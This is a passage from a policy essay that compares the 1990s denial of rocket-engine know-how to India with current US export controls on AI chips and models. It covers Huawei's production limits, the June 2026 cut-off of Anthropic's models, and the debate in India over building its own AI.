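The first concerns supplier cooperation. In an appendix, Goswami classes the space controls on India as having tight supply-chain control and close cooperation, which would make them an Iron Gate. Yet he also says that India overcame them partly with help from Russia, which he describes as outside the MTCR. These claims conflict as stated. Russia had promised to follow the MTCR's guidelines from November 1993, and it delivered India's stages after that date, with American acquiescence. A better description is that the suppliers cooperated closely in withholding the know-how but hardly at all in withholding the engines. The grid can't show this difference because it gives each technology a single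 cell.

Goswami also suggests that a country in India's position should spend 60% of its funds on domestic development and 40% on alternative suppliers. He says these numbers are only suggestive, but later writes that ISRO approximately followed the split and counts the case as confirming the framework's "predictive power". He gives no budget figures. For the cryogenic stage alone, ISRO budgeted Rs 300 crore for the Indian project, against Rs 235 crore for the original Russian contract, a split of 56 to 44 that is close to Goswami's. The rupee cost of the Russian contract later nearly doubled, which changed the split to roughly 40 to 60. Neither split tests the rule, since Goswami chose his numbers for illustration.

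The account of what India achieved is also too generous. In a shorter essay for the Takshashila Institution, Goswami calls India the "more optimistic" example of denial backfiring and says it innovated around the restriction instead of replicating what others had denied it. This is wrong for the cryogenic engine, since ISRO set out to make a one-to-one replacement for the Russian stage. Goswami's main evidence of success is India's cheap satellite launches. India built its reputation for these mostly with the Polar Satellite Launch Vehicle, which uses an engine based on French technology that India obtained through cooperation. The paper also credits India's launchers with "innovative reusable technologies", but none of the rockets India has in service is reusable.

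The dates in the forecasts don't come from the grids, which can suggest that China will adapt better than North Korea but not whether it will take five years or twenty-five. India needed almost 20 years to build its cryogenic stage, and Goswami himself says that ISRO took two decades to become largely autonomous. His prediction of a decade for China therefore depends on his judgement that China's money, talent and domestic market will roughly halve the time. That may be right, but the Indian case is not evidence for it. Goswami is also unsure which Indian case applies, since his final forecast compares the chip controls with the restrictions on India's nuclear programme, which belongs in a different cell.

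### The model cut-off of June 2026

On 9 June 2026, the American company Anthropic released two versions of a new AI model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a few partners, for defending computer systems. Three days later, the US government placed both under export controls.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order barred all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The government had acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, but it trained a new filter to block the technique. Axios' *Trump administration lifts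 restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that the government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Fable 5 became available again the next day.

Accounts differ on whether Washington lifted its restrictions on Mythos 5 for India. According to Financial Express' *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* (2026), it kept them. Anthropic says that the government lifted the controls on both models, but that Mythos 5 went back first to a set of approved American organisations, with access for international partners still under discussion. In both accounts India had to wait, and S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at India's IT ministry, said that the government could meanwhile check critical code with other models that were 60–70% as capable. Seth (2026) reported on 26 June, in *US assures India over AI 'kill switch' as 'Pax Silica' expands*, that New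 Delhi also said Washington had promised continued access to American AI.

The interruption was much shorter than the cryogenic denial, but it showed that India, Anthropic's second-largest market, was dependent in a way that ISRO never was. Nobody abroad could switch off a rocket stage once Russia had delivered it, whereas an American company can withdraw a model within hours if it runs on the company's own servers.

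Many Indians responded by calling for home-built AI. Abhay Karandikar, a member of the government think tank NITI Aayog, said that the order "only reinforces" India's need for self-reliance, but admitted that the country lagged in hardware (PSU Watch's *US AI export controls wake up call for India to be self-reliant*). Kumar reports in *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development* that the government began work on a strategy for AI infrastructure under domestic control. The investor Mohandas Pai proposed a fund of Rs 50,000 crore (about $5 billion) a year, almost five times the IndiaAI Mission's entire budget. In the reports of their remarks, neither Karandikar nor Pai cites the space programme or any other precedent.

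IMPRI, an Indian policy institute, invoked the space programme in May 2026, a month before the cut-off. It argued that private companies lacked the ambition to build frontier models, so the state should take the lead, as it had when Jawaharlal Nehru set up the atomic and space programmes. This argument is about who should fund and organise the work, and it doesn't depend on India having been denied technology.

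Others wanted India to rely on a wider range of suppliers. Sridhar Vembu, the founder of the software company Zoho, argued for smaller and open models, including Chinese ones, which users can run without the developer's permission. The Next Web's *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* reports his argument and Pai's proposal, but doesn't quote either man citing the space programme. It also reports venture capitalist Hemant Mohapatra's view that talent and access to computing power matter more than capital. The Pioneer's *The supercomputer India borrowed from Japan* presents a July computing deal with Japan as a middle way between building everything and renting it. Another article in India's World recommends that India become "source-agnostic", because both Washington and Beijing are considering new controls on chips and models.

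Bhandari's proposal falls between these camps. He calls the cut-off a wake-up call for people who thought that India's large market would guarantee it access, and wants the country to make something that other AI powers need. His main candidate is advanced packaging (joining several chips into one unit), which American export controls mostly don't cover. He mentions space only in passing, once for the satellite imagery that India shares for disaster management and once in a list of hard things the country has done. Despite its title, his article *Build, Not Buy* takes as its model ASML, a company that relied heavily on partners. ASML was a distant third in its market in the 1990s and became indispensable by working with a German lens maker, European governments and Intel.

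The most direct challenge to historical analogies came from Kapoor and Zutshi, of India's Institute for Competitiveness, in the Economic Times on 22 June. They recall that India sustained its nuclear programme without reliable outside help, but say that this "cannot be compared" with AI. A nuclear programme depends on physical facilities and reaches a threshold at which the country has the capability. Frontier AI keeps changing, so a country that matches today's best model may soon fall behind again. They don't discuss the space programme, but their objection seems to apply there too, since a rocket stage that reaches orbit has done what its builders wanted.

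Kapoor and Zutshi still want India to build its own AI. They call for ten companies like Sarvam, an Indian developer of AI models, and for an "AI continuity doctrine", meaning institutions that would keep the country supplied with advanced AI whatever the US government decides. Their preferred example is Singapore, which built up biomedical research over decades by recruiting foreign scientists and funding new institutes.

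Goswami also starts from the speed of change, but reaches the opposite conclusion. He argues that denial works worst in fast-moving fields, because restricted technology soon becomes widely available. Kapoor and Zutshi argue that by then it may no longer be the technology that matters. Who is right depends largely on whether a country needs AI that is good enough for a given task or AI that matches its rivals'.

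### China's own precedents

Chinese advocates of self-reliance have little need of the Indian example, because China has a better-known one of its own, which Goswami recounts in his essay. The United States imposed a near-total embargo in 1950, after China entered the Korean War. The Soviet Union supplied China with 156 major industrial projects, including blueprints and trained engineers, until the two countries fell out around 1960. China continued alone, tested a nuclear weapon in 1964 and put a satellite in orbit in 1970. Chinese leaders call these programmes "Two Bombs, One Satellite", and Xi Jinping has repeatedly held up the scientists behind them as a model for today's researchers.

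Goswami concludes that the embargo pushed China toward the Soviet Union and so helped create the rival that Washington feared. The timing partly undercuts this, because Mao Zedong's and Stalin's governments signed their alliance in February 1950, months before the Korean War began. China's case also differs from India's in the transfer of know-how, which mattered most in 1993. The Soviet Union taught China how to build factories and make things before leaving, whereas Russia delivered finished rocket stages to India and withheld the instruction. The Chinese case is therefore as much about the value of know-how transfer as about the benefits of denial.

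## Does the comparison hold for AI chips?

The two cases are most alike in what the United States allowed India and China to buy. In 1993 it let Russia deliver finished rocket stages to India but not the means of making them. Since January 2026 it has been willing to license sales of some powerful Nvidia chips to China, while still blocking the machines China would need to make chips as good. But rocket stages and AI chips are very different products, and most of the differences make it harder to catch up in chips.

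### A few stages, millions of chips

The GSLV has used only 20 cryogenic stages since 2001, but AI depends on total computing power, so a country needs millions of chips. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that the chips produced in 2026 by Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will have about one twenty-fifth of the total computing power of Nvidia's. The article summarises a longer report by the research group Epoch AI, which estimates 2026 output at 1.5 million chips for Huawei and 5.9 million for Nvidia. The average Nvidia chip also has six to seven times the computing power of the average Huawei chip.

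Defects land at random on a silicon wafer, so the share of chips that work falls exponentially with their area. Suppose that 70% of phone chips with an area of 137 mm² work. At 800 mm², close to the largest size a factory can print, the same density of defects leaves this share of working chips:

0.70^(800 ÷ 137) ≈ 0.12

A factory that does well with phone chips would therefore throw away 88% of its largest AI chips. This is probably why Huawei's main chip for 2026, the Ascend 950, has two pieces of about 400 mm² each, down from about 665 mm² each in the previous model. ISRO's suppliers also made many defective parts at first, but ISRO could keep going until it had one good engine.

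Huawei can partly make up for weak chips by linking more of them. Its current system joins 384 chips over a fast network, compared with 72 in Nvidia's, and Huawei plans a system with 8,192. Systems this large use more power and are harder to program, and Huawei hasn't published the measurements that would show how well they work.

### One seller, many suppliers

Washington had to persuade only one seller, which was short of money, to stop the transfer of know-how to India. An AI chip depends on companies in several countries. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States and TSMC makes them in Taiwan, using machines from the Dutch company ASML with German optics. Most of the memory comes from South Korea. Controls on China therefore need several governments to cooperate, but one missing item can hold up the whole industry.

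The main technology China lacks is extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints the finest circuits. Only ASML sells the machines, and it can't sell them to China. Without them, China's leading chip manufacturer, SMIC, fits about half as many transistors into each square millimetre as TSMC does for Nvidia's newest chips. SMIC can print finer circuits by making several passes with older machines, but this is slower and more expensive. Epoch AI doesn't expect China to have its own EUV machines until after 2030.

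Memory is an even tighter limit for now. The best AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor quickly. Epoch AI estimates that only 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips this year will use Chinese-made stacks. Another 750,000 will use slower memory, and about 510,000 will use foreign stacks that Chinese companies stockpiled or smuggled.

A long supply chain also has more places to leak. In 2024, Huawei got about $500 million of wafers from TSMC through a shell company and bought up foreign memory in the months before American controls took effect. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mentions trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. ISRO had no comparable black market for rocket stages. The leaks may not last, though, since Epoch AI expects the memory stockpile to run out this year.

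### A space agency and a commercial market

ISRO was the only customer for India's stage, which had to fit only one rocket. An AI chip has to run other companies' software, most of which is written for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. Huawei's equivalent is years behind. When DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still couldn't complete a training run and went back to Nvidia.

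The commercial market also helps China by paying for research. Huawei spent 192.3 billion yuan (about $27 billion) on research and development in 2025, according to the Takshashila Institution's *Should the US Sell Advanced GPUs to China?* That figure covers everything Huawei makes, but India's entire space budget for 1995–96 was $330 million. China also has far more engineers to work on the problem than ISRO ever had.

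### A fixed target and a moving one

The speed of change matters most. The KVD-1 was based on a 1960s design and was still useful in 2001, because chemistry limits the specific impulse of hydrogen and oxygen and engines were already close to that limit. The Indian copy is still in service. Most of India's communications satellites had outgrown the GSLV by the time its Indian stage worked, but the stage itself had not become obsolete.

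AI chips lose their value much faster. If the best chips improve by a fraction *g* each year, a country that is *L* years behind has chips that are worse by a factor of (1 + *g*)^*L*. The table is purely illustrative:

| Lag | Gap at 40% a year | Gap at 60% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 3.8 times | 6.6 times |
| 10 years | 29 times | 110 times |
| 22 years | 1,640 times | 31,000 times |

Four years is roughly Huawei's present lag. Ten is the middle of the range estimated earlier for the delay that the denial caused India, and 22 is about the time from the sanctions to India's first success. The 60% column is probably closer to recent experience, since Nvidia's B300 has 6.75 times the peak performance of the Ascend 950, which over four years implies improvement of about 61% a year. Such rates can't be expected to continue for 22 years, but even a ten-year lag would leave a country far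 from the frontier, and a country that took 22 years, as India did with its stage, would produce obsolete chips.

Falling costs help the latecomer. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a score of 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents a question.

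If costs fall 13-fold a year, a country with one twenty-fifth of the leader's computing power could run a given level of AI on the leader's original scale after ln 25 ÷ ln 13 ≈ 1.25 years. The price of a capability falls more slowly as it ages, by 4.7-fold a year after two years, and at that rate the wait is about 2.1 years. Both figures are probably too optimistic, because some of the fall in price comes from better chips, which the country may be unable to buy, and some from companies cutting their profit margins. The calculation also applies only to running a model, not training one.

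The leader's costs fall too, so the latecomer reaches any fixed level of capability without closing the relative gap. Controls are therefore a weak way to keep a particular capability out of China for good, but a much stronger way to keep China behind.

### China's record so far

Huawei has built large data centres despite the controls. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate how much power one data centre in Inner Mongolia can supply to its computers, then used Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips probably filled it. They estimated that it has about 113,000 Ascend chips in operation, equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. The site is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China, but it has only about 7% of the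 capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that it will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

Chinese chips have also become good enough for some demanding commercial work. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reported that in December 2026 DeepSeek released the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend chips. DeepSeek says the system already serves users at large scale. On the Ascend 950DT, a version with faster memory, it typically starts answering in 0.28 seconds and then produces about 138 tokens (pieces of words) a second, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026). These figures are for running a finished model, so they don't show that Huawei has solved the problems that caused R2's training to fail.

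DeepSeek reportedly wants at least 160,000 of these chips for a new data centre (Channel Insider's *DeepSeek Eyes 160,000 Huawei Chips for China AI Data Center* (2026)). That is half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make this year, and 160,000 of them would match only about 80,000 H100s.

The United States has meanwhile both tightened and loosened its controls. On 13 January 2026 the Commerce Department replaced its presumption of denial for Nvidia's H200 with case-by-case review. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) describes the conditions: shipments to China may not exceed half of those to American users, the chips must pass through a US laboratory so that Washington can collect a 25% tariff, and buyers must disclose who will use them remotely. Researchers estimated that this would allow just under a million H200s. An H200 has about the same raw processing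 power as an H100, so a million of them would exceed Huawei's whole output for the year, which Epoch AI puts at 880,000 H100-equivalents. But Beijing was reportedly approving imports selectively, sometimes on condition that companies also bought Chinese chips, so China may not have received that many.

Chinese companies had been renting Nvidia chips in data centres abroad, but Washington has tightened access again. Since 19 November, chips for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies have needed a licence, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Parekh (2026), in *AI*, says this route is closing at the same time as two others, smuggling and the use of American models' outputs to train Chinese ones. He expects the American lead to grow from between three and six months to about nine.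 Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also gives nine months as the upper end.

### Did the controls cause China's effort?

The Indian columnist T. K. Arun (2025) traces China's effort to make its own chip equipment to 2018, when the United States acted against the Chinese telecom companies Huawei and ZTE. In *Why Intel’s Chip Deal May Undercut India’s Push for Self-Reliance*, he says Chinese firms have since developed most of the equipment for making advanced chips, including substitutes for ASML's machines and Zeiss's optics.

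China's push to make its own chips began before the controls, so the controls alone don't explain it. China created its national chip investment fund, with about 139 billion yuan, in 2014, eight years before the first broad controls on AI chips in October 2022. Huawei released the first version of its AI chip software in 2018. Arun also overstates the results of that push, since SMIC still has no EUV machines.

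His argument is stronger if he means that controls sped the effort up. They gave Huawei customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia, and those customers now find faults in Huawei's chips and software that it can fix. China also started a much larger chip fund, of 344 billion yuan, in 2024. No one can know how much of this would have happened anyway, but Beijing clearly wants self-reliance for its own reasons. When Washington allowed sales of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip, to resume in July 2025, Beijing told companies including Alibaba and Tencent to stop buying it. Tang and Tran found no sign that the H200 licences were changing China's plans either.

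India's effort also began before the denial, with a study team in 1982. Denial made an existing plan urgent in both countries, but China had been funding its plan seriously for years, while ISRO had barely funded its own.

### What is the delay worth?

Pranay Kotasthane, the Takshashila Institution's specialist on chips, argues that American policy assumes that denying China chips will deny it computing power, and therefore AI. In his view the controls perhaps delayed China by two to three years in the most advanced chipmaking, but limiting its computing power did not deny it AI. Chinese companies made up for weaker chips with plentiful electricity, more efficient models and a large engineering workforce, and DeepSeek and Kimi became competitive with the best American developers.

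This is a strong argument, because Chinese models did stay within months of the frontier while Chinese chips were years behind. Its weakness is that the Chinese companies also trained on Nvidia chips, which they bought legally, smuggled or rented, and learned from the outputs of American models. Their success may therefore show that the controls leaked, rather than that chips matter little. The November rule will test this, but it is too recent to have produced evidence.

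Defenders of controls answer that matching the best model is not enough. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that China would match American models that year but that the United States would keep the more important advantage, its far larger stock of chips. A country with more chips can run more copies of a model, serve more users and try more experiments. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argues most forcefully for keeping this advantage. It calculates that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. On this view, the purpose of controls is to delay China, so a policy that does this has worked even if China catches up later.

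The think tank also says that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 wouldn't bring it to half of Nvidia's. This seems too strong, because by Epoch AI's figures, that increase from this year's level would take Huawei to 88 million H100-equivalents, almost four times Nvidia's 2026 output. The claim is roughly right only if one leaves out chips with foreign or slower memory.

The value of a delay also depends on what happens during it. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* places recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, at the center of the current debate. A delay of two or three years could be decisive if a lead compounds in this way, but it would matter much less if progress slowed or methods spread quickly. Wessner (2026) argues in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* that controls can delay China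 but can't secure American leadership without sustained investment at home.

So far, the controls seem to have greatly limited the scale of AI in China but done little to lower the quality of its best models. Epoch AI concludes that they made Huawei's progress "far harder, slower, and more expensive". The same could be said of ISRO's progress after 1993, but Huawei is trying to catch up with foreign chips that improve by half every year, and foreign rocket engines were not improving that fast.

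### India as a customer

India was the target of the 1992 engine denial, but it isn't the main target of today's chip controls. *AI Exports and the Dream of a "Tech West"* (Fedasiuk, 2026) sums up a common American view that the United States should export its computing power, just not to China. India's problem now is that it depends on a supplier that is mostly willing to sell.

Bhandari reports that the IndiaAI Mission had assembled about 38,000 GPUs by late 2025, against an original target of 10,000. If each GPU is counted as one H100, that is less than half the capacity of Horinger and about three quarters of what the AI Diffusion Rule's one-time licences would have allowed the whole country until 2027. Those limits might therefore have mattered sooner than they first appeared to. Bhandari complains that most of the government's recent papers on AI treat computing power as something to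 buy rather than make.

The dependence extends to software and skills. Kotasthane says Indian engineers have built their skills around CUDA, which makes them employable anywhere but ties Indian AI to one company's products. Nearly all of the 25 largest chip design companies have a design centre in India, but foreign firms own most of the designs. He wants the government to fund open software that lets programs switch between different makers' chips, which would cost far less than a chip factory. He also wants India to keep using open Chinese models, except in defence and other sensitive work. He thinks India would be worse off if the United States succeeded in denying China the technology, because India would be left with a single supplier.

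India is starting to manufacture chips, and Bhandari considers this programme more successful than the AI mission. Micron's assembly and test plant in Gujarat and Tata's packaging plant in Assam are close to commercial production. Tata is also building a factory at Dholera with the Taiwanese company PSMC and has signed an agreement with ASML for it. But the Dholera factory is planned to make chips with features of 28 nanometres and larger, several generations behind those in an AI processor. ISRO already had long experience with large liquid engines when Russia withdrew its know-how, whereas India has no comparable experience of making advanced chips.

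Arun worries that foreign supply will keep it that way. He argues that the United States has an interest in selling India fairly advanced chips, because this removes the urgency of developing its own, and that Intel's plan to make chips with Tata could have the same effect. He also warns that Tata, with its large American business, would have to obey if Washington ever barred sales to the Indian military. (He writes as if the AI Diffusion Rule's tiers were still in force in December 2025, seven months after its withdrawal, but the warning doesn't depend on them.)

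ISRO's history partly supports him, because it dropped its own engine design once it could buy the Russian one. But ISRO had also neglected its cryogenic work when it had no foreign engine to rely on, and after 1993 it kept developing its own stage while Russian ones were still arriving. ISRO set its own design aside when it expected the know-how to come with the Russian engines, but kept working when it knew it would have to learn the rest alone.
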